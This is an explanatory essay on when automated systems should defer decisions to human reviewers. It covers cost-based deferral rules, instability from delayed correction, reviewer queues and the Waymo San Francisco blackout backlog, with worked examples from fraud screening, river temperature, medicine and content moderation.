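The rule goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which considers machines that classify patterns but may decline difficult ones. The more often such a machine declines, the fewer errors it makes. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* restates Chow's solution as a comparison of losses, in which the machine should decline a case when the expected loss from classifying it is greater than the loss from declining.

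Chow's "reject option" has a fixed cost, whatever happens to the case afterwards. Researchers on "learning to defer" also estimate how well the person who receives the case will decide it. If a mistake costs the same whoever makes it, the system should defer when

machine's error probability × cost of an error > cost of review + reviewer's error probability × cost of an error.

Suppose a wrong payment costs a bank $1,000 and the software has an 8% chance of being wrong about this one. Acting automatically has an expected cost of $80 (0.08 × $1,000). A review costs $20 and the reviewer is wrong 3% of the time, so deferring has an expected cost of $50 ($20 + 0.03 × $1,000), which is $30 less. If delay costs $10 an hour, a three-hour wait cancels that saving, and a bank that expects a longer wait should let the software decide.

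*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives an equivalent test for consulting any expert, human or model. Consulting is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss by more than the fee. Here it reduces the expected loss from $80 to $30 for a fee of $20.

A reviewer's reliability and the cost of deferral may change during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, criticise most earlier work for assuming that experts are equally reliable at all times. Their system uses the expert's recent results to predict how reliable the expert will be on the next case. In the payment example, a tired reviewer with a 6% error rate would bring the cost of deferral to $80, so deferring would save nothing even if the answer came immediately. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) notes that the cost of deferral also rises when reviewers are busy.

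A system can shorten the wait by alerting the reviewer, but the alert distracts the reviewer from other work. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013) applies the expected cost of delayed action to email alerts. The program it describes would alert someone only if the loss from leaving a message until they next checked exceeded the cost of distracting them now. If a fraud reviewer would otherwise reach the payment in two hours, an alert answered immediately would save $20, so it would be worthwhile only if the interruption cost less than $20. Grouping several cases into one alert may justify an interruption that no single case would.

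Another way to save time is to ask the reviewer a smaller question. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) divided the assessment of scientific papers into ten aspects, such as novelty and soundness. A language model assessed all ten, and the system chose which ones to take from human reviewers. On about 3,400 conference papers, it predicted the final scores about as well as full human review did, using only 20–30% of the human information. In the paper's linear model, a person's view of an aspect is more useful when the aspect matters to the final score and the language model's assessment leaves a lot of uncertainty about it. By the same reasoning, a fraud team that trusts the software's reading of an invoice but doubts the account number could ask someone to confirm only the number.

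The system may also be able to make progress while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers an agent that can search for missing information or ask a person. Another search is worthwhile if it costs less than its chance of success multiplied by what success would save, which is the fee for the answer and the expected wait. In one numerical example, the agent asks immediately when submitting a question costs 1.5 or less, but only after six failed searches when it costs 60. Once it has asked, it keeps searching until five searches have failed, then waits.

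Practical advice for AI agents is often much cruder. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends escalating to a person if the agent's chance of success is below some threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if it costs more than the agent may spend alone. The rule is easy to apply and doesn't require anyone to estimate a reviewer's error rate. But it ignores the harm caused by waiting, so an agent following it would send the $1,000 payment for review whether the reviewer takes five minutes or five hours.

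The guide's advice to require approval before every irreversible action makes more sense when a person's permission matters in itself. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) allows for this. Its account of when a question is worth asking considers whether the answer would change what the system is permitted to do, as well as what it believes.

### How accurate must the reviewer be?

The payment example assumed a reviewer with a 3% error rate. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) examines how accurate a reviewer has to be before deferral improves on automation. It studies the Columbia River in the north-western United States, where water above 18°C can harm migrating salmon. A model estimates from weather and river-flow data whether the water is too warm that day. The paper uses illustrative costs of 100 for missing a warm day, 3 for a false alarm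 and 1 for an expert review.

With a perfect reviewer, these costs produce two different thresholds for review. If the model classifies the river as safe, an error would mean a missed warm day, so an expert should check whenever the chance of error exceeds 1%. If it classifies the river as too warm, an error would only be a false alarm, so the threshold is about 33%. With a single confidence threshold, experts would review too few of the safe verdicts or too many of the warnings.

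Deferring cases to a reviewer improves overall accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model would have been on those same cases. On the days that Yu and colleagues' system deferred, the model would have been right 93.05% of the time, so a reviewer would have to be more accurate than that to help. The model alone was right on 92.7% of all test days. In simulations, adding a reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered that figure to 91.3%, and adding one who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

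The model did slightly better on the days it handed over for review than on the test days as a whole, probably because the rule targets harmful errors, which aren't necessarily the most likely ones. It defers many days that are almost certainly safe because a miss would do so much harm, and it lets the model issue doubtful warnings without review because false alarms do little harm.

For the same reason, a reviewer below the break-even accuracy can still save money. When the reviewer was right only 70% of the time and the system took this into account, overall accuracy fell to 84.2%, but the average cost was 1.56 a day, compared with about 2.6 for the model alone. Making the model issue warnings more readily, with no human review, lowered the cost further, to 0.596. Chow's rule with a perfect reviewer lowered it to 0.416. When false alarms are this cheap, a more cautious automatic decision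 provides most of the benefit of review without the wait.

Chow's rule also had a lower daily cost than the researchers' own system, which combined six signals of uncertainty and had a cost of 0.567. Their system was slightly better at ranking which of the model's answers were likely to be wrong, but it sent 44% of days to the expert, compared with 31% under Chow's rule. Across 13 models, however, the researchers' system had the lower cost for six.

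Yu and colleagues also applied the original model to ten other river stations, where it was wrong on between 34% and 83% of days. A check for unfamiliar data flagged every day, so the system deferred every decision. This was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but only if reviewers were perfect and had unlimited time. Deferring everything is a reasonable emergency measure, but it means the decision is no longer automated.

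All the reviewers in the study were simulated, and they were as likely to be wrong on an easy day as on a hard one. Real reviewers may well struggle with the same cases that confuse the model. An organisation that wants to use the break-even figure should therefore measure its reviewers' accuracy on the cases they receive, since their average across all cases could be misleadingly high.

### Deferring before the damage is done

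All these rules assess only the current decision. In medicine, a system that follows them may defer too late, because a patient can seem well while a poor treatment is reducing the chance of recovery. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021) therefore compares deferring now with deferring one step later. Both calculations include the patient's long-term outcome and any later deferrals. The system defers if doing so now is sufficiently likely to lead to a better outcome, after subtracting a penalty for using the expert's time.

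Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial problem in which a patient moves through eight states. The sixth state carries a penalty of 5, and the other seven give a reward of 1. In the second, third and fourth states, the program's usual choices make the sixth more likely, but the immediate reward is still 1. A method based only on the next reward defers to the expert when the patient is already in the sixth state. Their method defers in the earlier states, when the expert can still steer the patient away from the sixth.

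They also tested the method on the records of 32,960 people with HIV. The virus can evolve resistance to a drug, so a poor choice may take months to show. In one of two studies, the treatment program alone scored 5.8 on their outcome measure, and the policy that stood in for the expert scored 14.1. The combination scored 14.8 and deferred 34% of the time. A short-sighted version of the method scored 9.7, even though it deferred 53% of the time.

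In a simulation of diabetes treatment, where the effects of insulin appear quickly, the two versions scored almost the same (36.9 and 36.8), so looking ahead seems to matter most when harm is slow to appear. No doctors took part in these tests, and the scores are estimates from models of how patients respond.

An earlier version of the work, *Pre-emptive learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021), also measured how widely outcomes varied. In its artificial problem, leaving the machine in control after the method recommended deferring increased the variance of the patient's total reward. The increase was larger when the method had recommended deferring early.

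*Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* warns that a system that abstains too readily can withhold well-supported recommendations and delay care. Joshi and colleagues address this by assigning a penalty to each deferral. They suggest a lower penalty in critical care than in the treatment of chronic illness, so that the program defers sooner. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) argues that the more immediate and irreversible a program's actions are, the stronger the evidence for giving it authority should be.

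Joshi and colleagues assume that the expert takes over as soon as the program defers, which a hospital may not be able to arrange. If a doctor usually responds six hours after a request, the program has to decide whether to request a doctor now or later based on what the patient's condition will be when the doctor responds. It may therefore need to send the request while the patient still looks well.

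## How can late correction make a system swing?

A doctor who arrives six hours after a call can examine the patient again before acting, but many corrections are made without checking the current situation. The bank in the earlier example, for instance, tightened its fraud filter because of the previous week's scams. This is delayed feedback, which is correction that responds to a past state of a system and arrives after that state has changed. It can make a quantity swing back and forth even when nothing outside the system is changing.

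### A shower with a long pipe

Someone steps into a cold shower and turns up the hot water. The water takes several seconds to travel from the tap to the shower head, so the shower still feels cold, and they turn the tap further. By the time the first warm water arrives, much hotter water is already in the pipe behind it. They turn the tap back, feel no change for several seconds, turn it back too far, and are soon cold again.

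*Stability and Control of Functional Differential Equations* uses this example and concludes that any bather who is impatient enough will get scalded. The temperature at the shower head is a poor guide because it doesn't reflect the water already in the pipe. *A Convex Solution of the H∞-Optimal Controller Synthesis Problem for Multi-Delay Systems* (2018) notes that when several people share a limited supply of hot water, each person's adjustments also change everyone else's temperature.

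The simplest equation for this behaviour has only two constants. Let u be the error, which is how far the system is above or below its target. Let b be the correction rate and τ the delay. Then

rate of change of u at time t = −b × u(t − τ).

Suppose a bank's fraud team should hold 500 payments an hour but has been holding 600 for some time. It starts adjusting its filter at a rate of b = 0.5 an hour, so when the error is 100, it lowers the hourly number of holds by 50 each hour. If the team knew the current error, it would make smaller cuts as the number approached 500. But it knows only what the error was some time ago, so it keeps cutting at the old pace.

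| Delay | b × delay | Payments held per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.25 | Fall towards 500 and never go below it |
| 2 hours | 1 | Fall to 450, then settle at 500 after smaller and smaller swings |
| 4 hours | 2 | Fall to 350, rise to about 708, and swing further each time |

With the four-hour delay, the number held falls to 500 after two hours, but the team keeps cutting for another four hours because the figures it sees still show too many holds.

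### The two boundaries

How the error behaves depends only on the correction rate multiplied by the delay, b × τ. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020) gives the thresholds. If b × τ is no more than 1/e (about 0.37), the error shrinks to zero without overshooting. Between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), the error overshoots repeatedly but by less each time. Above π/2, the swings keep growing. For the fraud team, overshooting begins once the delay passes about 0.74 hours (44 minutes), and the swings grow once it passes about 3.14 hours.

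The lower boundary is the largest value of b at which the error can decline smoothly, in proportion to e^(−st) for some rate s. Substituting this into the equation gives b = s × e^(−sτ). The right-hand side is largest when s = 1/τ, where it equals 1/(eτ). If b is higher than that, no value of s satisfies the equation, so the error cannot decline smoothly.

To find the upper boundary, suppose the error keeps swinging by the same amount, like a sine wave. The error changes fastest as it passes through zero, so the correction must be strongest then. The correction is strongest when it responds to a peak in the error, and the last peak came a quarter of a swing earlier, so the delay must be a quarter of a swing. This gives b × τ = π/2. At the stability limit, one full swing therefore lasts four times the delay, as *Delayed Dynamics with Transient Resonating Oscillations* (2022) notes. For the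 fraud team, that is about twelve and a half hours.

A team whose findings take twice as long to arrive must therefore correct at half the rate to be equally stable. If the delay is four hours, the fraud team has to lower b from 0.5 to below 0.39 to stop the swings from growing, and to about 0.09 to avoid overshooting.

When the delay is four hours, a correction rate of 0.09 removes the error fastest in the long run. At the 1/e boundary, the error eventually shrinks by a little under two-thirds over each delay. A higher rate first brings the error to zero sooner, but the error then overshoots and takes longer to settle.

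### Institutions that punish late

Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, applies this mathematics to institutions such as content moderators and financial supervisors. In the model, people gain something from "radical" behaviour, and an institution punishes them with a probability that rises with the share of radicals. The institution works from the share as it was some time ago. If x is the share of radicals, a is what they gain, C is the cost of being punished, p is the probability of punishment and Δ is the delay, then

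rate of change of x = x(1 − x) × [a − C × p(x at time t − Δ)].

The population is in balance at the share x* where the expected punishment, C × p, just cancels the gain. Without a delay this balance is always stable. Close to it, the model reduces to the delayed-correction equation, with

b = C × x*(1 − x*) × (steepness of p at x*),

so the critical delay is π/(2b). In Itkin's numerical example, a is 2, C is 7, and the balance is at about 63% radicals. The critical delay is then 0.47 units of time. Making the institution's response twice as sharp reduces it to about 0.25. An institution that tolerates everything up to some threshold and then cracks down therefore has less time to react than one that responds gradually.

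The share of radicals must stay between zero and one, so the swings in this model cannot grow forever. Itkin proves that when the delay is just past the critical value, the swings are small and settle at a steady size.

Itkin then simulated 240 agents on a network. At each of 500 steps, every agent chose loyal, moderate or radical behaviour, and the institution punished agents according to how much radical activity it had seen some steps earlier. "Fixed" agents chose with the same probabilities throughout. "Reactive" agents responded at once to the latest alarm level and had no memory. "Learning" agents gradually learned which actions worked best through Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method. This table shows the percentage of the 50 runs for each combination that Itkin classed as "runaway".

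| Delay (steps) | Fixed | Reactive | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

A run counts as "runaway" if radicals exceeded 40% of the population at some point in its second half. The word is misleading because the radicals never took over. Their share went through large but bounded oscillations, and its average over that half never exceeded 30% in any such run. The percentage of runs counted as runaway also depends on the cut-off. For reactive agents at a delay of 20, it is 100% with a cut-off of 30% and 64% with a cut-off of 50%.

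The reactive agents swing because they turn radical whenever the alarm is low, and the punishment arrives only after they have all done so. They then retreat together, the alarm falls, and the cycle starts again. With no delay, every reactive run was stable. With a delay of two steps, 90% of runs were still stable, but with three steps, 62% were runaway.

Itkin concludes that quick reactions to old signals cause the swings, and that learning partly protects against them because learning agents remember past punishments. The evidence that learning helps is mixed. Learning agents swung less than reactive ones when there was a delay, but only about 42% of their runs were stable even without one. Delay did not affect the fixed agents because they were designed not to respond to anything the institution did.

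A gentler response helped here too. With learning agents and a delay of 15 steps, runaway occurred in 64% of runs under the sharpest response and 16% under the most gradual. Itkin also tried a regulator that learned how much force to use. Runaway fell from 32% to 20% of runs while milder oscillation rose from 32% to 40%, but with 50 runs the improvement could be due to chance. The regulator still received equally outdated information, so it may only have been able to make large swings smaller.

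Late action can also fail without causing swings. In *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (2026), a companion paper, Itkin cites a simulation by Truong and colleagues in which taking down illegal content had a negligible effect once the delay exceeded about two weeks. The companion paper adds classification mistakes to the delay and finds that delay made the population unstable, while mistakes led the institution to punish useful members and spare dangerous ones. An organisation that defers decisions to reduce its mistakes may therefore be exchanging mistakes for instability.

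### Checking language models too late

Groups of AI agents can pass false claims to one another, so developers sometimes add a verifier that looks up evidence and corrects them. The verifier needs time, and meanwhile the other agents may have repeated the claim or dropped it. In *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which Itkin revised in September, the agents' error changes in steps:

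next error = a × current error − β × error from δ steps before.

Here a is the share of the error that survives the agents' own discussion, and β is the strength of the verifier's correction. When a is between 0 and 1 and the delay is one step, the error settles only if β is below 1. In the limiting case where discussion barely reduces the error, β must be below about 0.62 at a delay of two steps and about 0.28 at five. The general limit in that case, for a delay of δ steps, is 2 × sin(π/(4δ + 2)). For long delays it approaches π/(2δ), as in the shower equation.

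The number of false claims can overshoot when correction is late, even though it cannot be negative. Itkin gives an example that can be pictured as a group producing one new false claim every round while a verifier removes as many as there were a round earlier, up to two. Starting from none, the number of false claims goes 0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 0 and then repeats. If the verifier knew the current count, the number would rise to one and stay there.

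Itkin tested the idea on six language models with eight questions that have numerical answers. A separate program calculated a suggested answer from the agents' error, either current or five steps old, and the agents had instructions to follow the suggestion and one another's estimates. At a strength of 0.5, the equation predicts stability with the current error and growing swings with the old one. Five of the six models gave clearly more variable answers with the old error, and Qwen3.6-35B's answers were nearly five times as variable. In those five models, at least 96% of runs with the old error overshot the true answer in both directions, compared with at most 4% with the current one.

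The experiment shows that language models will pass on a delayed correction, including its swings. Because the program already had the right answers and imposed the equation itself, the experiment does not show that an ordinary verifier would correct the models this way.

A larger study in September 2026 used something closer to ordinary fact-checking. Three agents discussed each of 400 factual questions with four other participants that always gave wrong answers. A verifier, which was the same language model with access to reference material, commented on either the latest answers or those from five steps earlier. Itkin wanted to know whether the share of wrong answers fluctuated more with the longer delay. But the agents often declined to answer, which counted as neither right nor wrong. Depending on how one fills these gaps, the average fluctuation could have risen or fallen by up to 0.21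 on one set of 200 questions and by up to about 0.14 on the other. The study therefore doesn't show whether the longer delay increased or reduced fluctuation.

The punishment and verification models both come from preprints by one independent researcher. The stability limits are well supported because they follow from well-known mathematics, but it is much less certain whether real institutions or groups of AI agents behave as the equations describe.

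### The beer distribution game

Sterman (1987) provides better evidence that people overcorrect when results are late. *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, published in *Management Science* in 1989, examines an MIT classroom exercise called the beer distribution game. Each team has four players, who act as a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week they fill the orders they receive and decide how much to order from the next player up the chain or, for the factory, how much to brew. Beer takes at least three weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each unfilled order costs a dollar. The players may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers want.

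Customers order four cases a week at first, then eight from week five until the end of the game. Sterman collected records from 192 players and analysed the 44, in 11 teams, whose bookkeeping was reliable. Orders at the factory peaked at 32 cases on average, an increase of 28, which was seven times the increase in customer orders. Orders then collapsed as unwanted beer piled up, in a cycle that lasted about 21 weeks. The teams' costs were ten times what they would have been under a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings and the same information.

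The main cause was that players forgot about beer they had already ordered, counting on average only about a third of it. Sterman compares this to a diner who is still hungry and orders another meal every time the waiter passes. One factory player completely ignored the beer on its way and each week ordered about two-thirds of the shortage. The distributor's orders rose from four cases to 20, but this player's own orders rose from four to 50. Another factory player counted all the beer on its way and made up about a third of the shortage each week. The distributor's orders to that player surged further, to 50, but the player passed on only 85% of the surge.

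In Sterman's simulations, the best rule was to count everything on order and then correct the whole shortage at once. So people need to correct gently mainly when they look only at the delayed result. A bather who knew how much hot water was in the pipe could turn the tap more boldly. Similarly, a fraud team can respond more firmly without overshooting if it tracks filter changes that haven't yet affected its figures.

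The players rarely realised that they had caused the swings. When Sterman asked them afterwards to sketch customer demand, most drew a steep rise followed by a collapse, and some refused to believe that it had been almost constant. A fraud team might similarly blame waves of scams for a pattern that its own adjustments had created. One clue that the adjustments were responsible would be a swing that repeats regularly, at intervals roughly four times as long as the team's findings take to arrive.

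AI agents do better at the game but still have this problem. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had language models play all four roles. The best setup cut costs by up to 80% compared with teams of students. But when the researchers ran the game 30 times with identical customer demand, the orders differed from run to run. The differences were slight for the retailer and largest for the distributor and factory, and they grew over the weeks. With GPT-5 mini, the average cost was 3,927 and the highest was 8,644.

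Long and colleagues found that taking a majority vote among 10 or 100 answers for each order made little difference. They blame the models' ordering policies, which overreact to shortages and neglect beer already on its way, just as Sterman's players did. Limiting each agent's spending worked better, reducing total costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, because agents that ran out of stock could no longer place enormous orders. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may have better policies.

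### When a delay causes no swings

Some systems remain stable however long the delay, including a class of models from Iijima (2012), cited by Itkin, in which delay never upsets the balance between competing strategies. The spread of the delays also matters. When delays follow an exponential distribution, with many short and a few very long, Haskovec finds that overshooting begins once b multiplied by the average delay passes 0.25 instead of 0.37. But the swings always die out, even if the average delay is very long, because the prompt corrections dampen the swings that the late ones would cause. A review team that answers some cases quickly may therefore be safer than one that releases every answer after the same long wait.

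More importantly, a one-off decision has no feedback loop. Antonio's payment for the gold did not influence the exchange rate that moved against him, and the bank's eventual answer did not lead to another correction, so a gentler review would not have helped him.

Late correction can cause swings only if decisions repeat and each one changes the conditions that later decisions respond to. Itkin's fixed agents behaved the same way whatever the institution did, so delay had no effect. A reviewer who checks the current facts before answering also avoids acting on an old error. This is often easy with a held payment, because the amount and the recipient stay the same while the reviewer investigates.

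Feedback loops are more likely in the rules that decide which payments to hold. Scammers change their methods when a filter catches them, and honest customers split up or reroute payments that it keeps stopping. If the bank adjusts the filter using results from before those changes, it can end up correcting for behavior that its own earlier decisions have already altered. The review process can also create loops, as when a growing backlog lengthens the delay or traders rush to sell before an expected trading halt.

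## What happens when more cases are deferred than people can review?

The rule for deferring a single case treats the reviewer's delay as fixed. But the delay depends on how many other cases are waiting, so a deferral that makes sense on its own can be a mistake when hundreds of similar systems defer at once. The limit is review capacity, the number of deferred cases that reviewers can settle in a given time.

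### Why waits rise so steeply

Suppose a fraud reviewer settles 30 held payments an hour on average. The simplest queueing model assumes that payments arrive at random, independently of one another and at a steady average rate. Review times follow an exponential distribution, so a few are very long. The reviewer takes payments in order and never rests while one is waiting, and no payment leaves the queue unreviewed. In the long run, the average time in hours from a payment's arrival to the reviewer's answer is then

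1 / (payments settled per hour − payments arriving per hour).

| Payments arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time until an answer | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes | 1 |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 4 |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 9 |
| 29 | 97% | 60 minutes | 29 |
| 60 | 100% | Keeps rising | Grows by 30 every hour |

Going from 24 payments an hour to 29 adds about a fifth to the work but makes each payment take six times as long to get through review, because a reviewer can't save up idle time. If payments arrived at even intervals and each took exactly two minutes, there would be no queue even at 29 an hour. With random arrivals, more than 30 payments arrive in some hours, while in others the reviewer is left with nothing to do. Only the reviewer's spare capacity can clear the backlog from the busy hours. At 24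 an hour, the reviewer has time for six more payments an hour, so a backlog of ten takes about an hour and 40 minutes to clear. At 29 an hour it takes ten hours, and another surge will probably come before then.

The waits also become less predictable. In this model, the standard deviation of the time until an answer equals the average, so both rise together. One payment in 20 takes more than half an hour when 24 payments arrive per hour, and more than three hours when 29 do.

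Large teams answer faster. If ten such reviewers share one queue that receives 290 payments an hour, each is as busy as the single reviewer with 29, but the average time until an answer is only about seven minutes. One reviewer's long case causes less delay when nine others can take the next payment, and chance surges are smaller relative to the total. However, this advantage depends on payments arriving independently.

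### When many systems ask at once

If an average of 24 payments arrive for review independently each hour, the number in a given hour usually differs from 24 by about five. Chance alone would almost never produce an hour with 60, but a single event, such as a change in the format of payment messages, could easily do so by lowering the software's confidence in many payments at once. Copies of the same program are especially prone to this because they tend to have low confidence in the same kinds of payments.

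Suppose arrivals jump from 24 to 60 payments an hour for one hour, then return to normal. The surge leaves about 30 extra payments in the queue, which take five hours to clear. They would take 30 hours to clear if the normal rate were 29. Sharing the queue among ten reviewers doesn't help if the surge is also ten times as large. An organisation that plans its review team around the average number of requests can therefore have short waits for months and then fail badly when a surge arrives.

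### The San Francisco blackout

This happened to Waymo's driverless taxis on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that their choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests for confirmation came at once that a backlog formed, leaving some cars waiting in streets that were already congested. Waymo had introduced the checks out of caution when it first deployed its cars, and says they had worked during smaller outages.

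Waymo did not release the number of stalled cars at first, citing trade secrets at a hearing in January 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. It later gave the state regulator figures that appear in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing on behalf of the city's transport, police, fire and emergency departments. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were operating in the outage area. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", in which a car stalled for more than two minutes. In 96% of these, the car eventually drove on and nobody had to retrieve it.

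That is nearly two stoppages per car. Some later accounts confuse the number of stoppages with the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a hearing summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both refer to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis. The remaining 4% of stoppages is about 64, close to the 62 manual retrievals Waymo reported to KQED.

Most of the stalled cars were therefore able to continue, but they blocked traffic until then. The city counted 42 separate reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one driverless car. Seven involved Waymo cars blocking public transport, including one that delayed a transit vehicle by 41 minutes.

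According to fire department records, Waymo cars disrupted three emergency responses. At the substation fire, firefighters had to move one of the cars to make room for more fire engines. An ambulance that set out for another emergency at 5:14 p.m. encountered a disabled Waymo on the way. City staff called the company at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At the third emergency, a Waymo completely blocked a street that an additional fire crew needed.

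The calls about these cars went into a second queue. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, Waymo said at the later hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. The same event therefore overloaded both queues and delayed the people who could have reduced the harm from the first.

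Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. Refusing new passengers doesn't free cars that are already stuck. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law scholar Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators may have needed to free particular cars first. A system that treats each car's request separately would have no basis for putting those cars first. Smith also suggests that sorting and assigning requests poorly can create spiralling delays, longer than a shortage of operators alone would cause.

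Smith had argued before the blackout that a car's level of automation should depend on what it does while waiting for help. Under the industry's standard classification, a level 4 car can reach a safe condition without a person, while a level 3 car may need a person to take over. In Smith's view, a car that pauses in a lane of moving traffic, where a human driver would not, is arguably only level 3. A car waiting at the kerb does far less harm than one waiting in a junction.

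### How much of the disruption did Waymo cause?

Waymo's account supports the backlog explanation. Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety specialist, came to a similar view in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, which quotes him calling it an "operational management failure". A few days before Waymo gave its account, experts who spoke to Axios for *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) thought the blackout might have cut the mobile service that connected cars to operators. Smith also considered that possibility, and thought the cars might instead have rejected the operators' suggestions.

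Even so, nobody outside Waymo can say how many of the 1,593 stoppages came from slow answers. Waymo told the regulator that it cannot always determine whether a car needed the help it received unless an expert examines the stop. The city didn't have the length or location of each stoppage because Waymo had claimed confidentiality for those details.

The city also cautions that the effects of the outage are hard to separate from the extra work that stranded cars created. Calls to 911 were about 40% above the daily average, and most had nothing to do with driverless cars. The rise from six incidents to 42 may partly reflect worse traffic in general. But the city thinks 42 is an undercount, because staff were too busy to record everything. It documented at least four incidents in which first responders moved a stranded car, while Waymo knew of two.

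The individual delays are stronger evidence than the totals because the records show a particular Waymo in an ambulance's way and a particular dispatcher on hold. The hotline had also failed earlier, when there was no citywide blackout. Over a few hours in June 2025, dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes and got no effective response until the mayor texted the company.

### Rules that take the queue into account

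A system can defer fewer cases as the queue gets longer. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, derive a rule of this kind for social media posts. They note that in 2023 Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or four million a month per reviewer. In their model, software provisionally keeps or removes each post, then decides whether to send it to a reviewer, who can reverse the provisional decision. They assume that reviewers are always right and that the platform knows how long people will keep viewing each post.

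If no one reviews a post, a mistake by the software does harm for the whole of the post's lifetime. The rule is to send a post for review only if

weight × expected loss per hour × lifetime ≥ number of similar posts already waiting.

The left-hand side is the loss that a review could prevent. The queue on the right-hand side stands in for the harm that one more post would cause by delaying others. The weight is 1 divided by the square root of (number of kinds of post × longest lifetime).

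Suppose two kinds of post each have a lifetime of 200 hours, so the weight is 1/20. If leaving the more doubtful kind to the software causes an average loss of 0.5 an hour, the left-hand side is 5, and the system sends these posts for review while no more than five are waiting. If the loss for the other kind is only 0.1 an hour, its limit is one. The system adjusts the length of each queue for how quickly reviewers can settle that kind of post, and a reviewer who becomes free takes the oldest post from the queue with the longest adjusted length.

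Lykouris and Weng compare this with simpler policies, using an example in which one post arrives every hour and a reviewer needs two hours for each. An ideal policy would send half of the posts to the reviewer immediately and leave the rest to the software, so it would incur half of the loss that occurs without any review. A policy that sends every post to the reviewer incurs at least two-thirds of that loss over a long period, because the queue grows without limit and the reviewer ends up checking posts that people have stopped viewing. Fixed thresholds can do as badly as having no reviewers, because every post may fall on the side that is left to the software.

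Another simulation varied the number of reviewers on a platform. For four-fifths of the time, the platform had nine reviewers, who could handle three-quarters of the posts. For the rest, it had two, who could handle only a sixth. The excess loss under the new rule stayed close to zero, well below that of all five alternatives. One alternative used the arrival rates and the number of reviewers at every moment, but not the length of the queue. Good forecasts of average demand therefore seem to be a poor substitute for knowing how many cases are waiting.

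The rule can fail if the software is still learning from reviewers' verdicts. In another simulation, a large backlog of one kind of post kept reviewers from seeing a second kind, 95% of which was harmful. The software had no verdicts on those posts to learn from, so it left them all up. Lykouris and Weng solve this by reserving one priority place in the queue for a post whose review would help the software learn. A bank might similarly want to keep checking a few payments of a type it otherwise stops reviewing during a busy period.

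### What one more case costs everyone else

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, put a price on the queue. Their model has random arrivals, exponential review times and reviewers who never make mistakes, as well as software whose reliability changes from time to time. The system should send a case for review if

expected cost of the software's error ≥ review fee + cost of making the queue one case longer.

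The last term includes the delay to other people's cases. Take the earlier payment, for which the software's expected error cost is $80 and a review costs $20. Suppose each payment costs $10 for every hour until its review is complete, and one reviewer, who settles 30 payments an hour, already has ten to deal with. The new payment will take about 22 minutes, and it will also delay payments that arrive behind it until the queue next empties. If 24 payments continue to join the queue each hour, the combined delay, including the new payment's own 22 minutes, is 11 / (30 − 24) hours, or 110 minutes. That delay costs about $18, so sending the payment for review costs about $38 in total, which is worthwhile because it is less than the $80 expected error cost.

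If 29 payments join each hour, the same addition causes 11 hours of delay in total and costs $110. The software should then decide the payment itself, even though the queue is no longer than before and the new payment would still take 22 minutes. A bank that counts only the delay to that payment would send it for review in both cases.

Wang and Rachev prove that the bar for review rises as the queue grows. How the bar should change when the software becomes less reliable is less clear. Mistakes then do more harm, which is a reason to review more cases, but many more doubtful cases are also likely to arrive soon, which is a reason to save the reviewers' time. Wang and Rachev conclude that the bar should fall, but only by assuming that the first reason outweighs the second. They think this is typical when a missed error does far more harm than a delay. The assumption may not hold in a blackout,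 when a delay can hold up an ambulance.

No rule works if cases that are too risky to leave to the software arrive faster, on average, than reviewers can settle them. The organisation must then hire more reviewers, accept fewer cases, let the queue grow forever, or let the software take risks that the organisation considers unacceptable. Staying within this limit isn't enough for a service like Waymo's, because the limit uses a long-run average and a queue that clears by the next morning counts as stable in the model.

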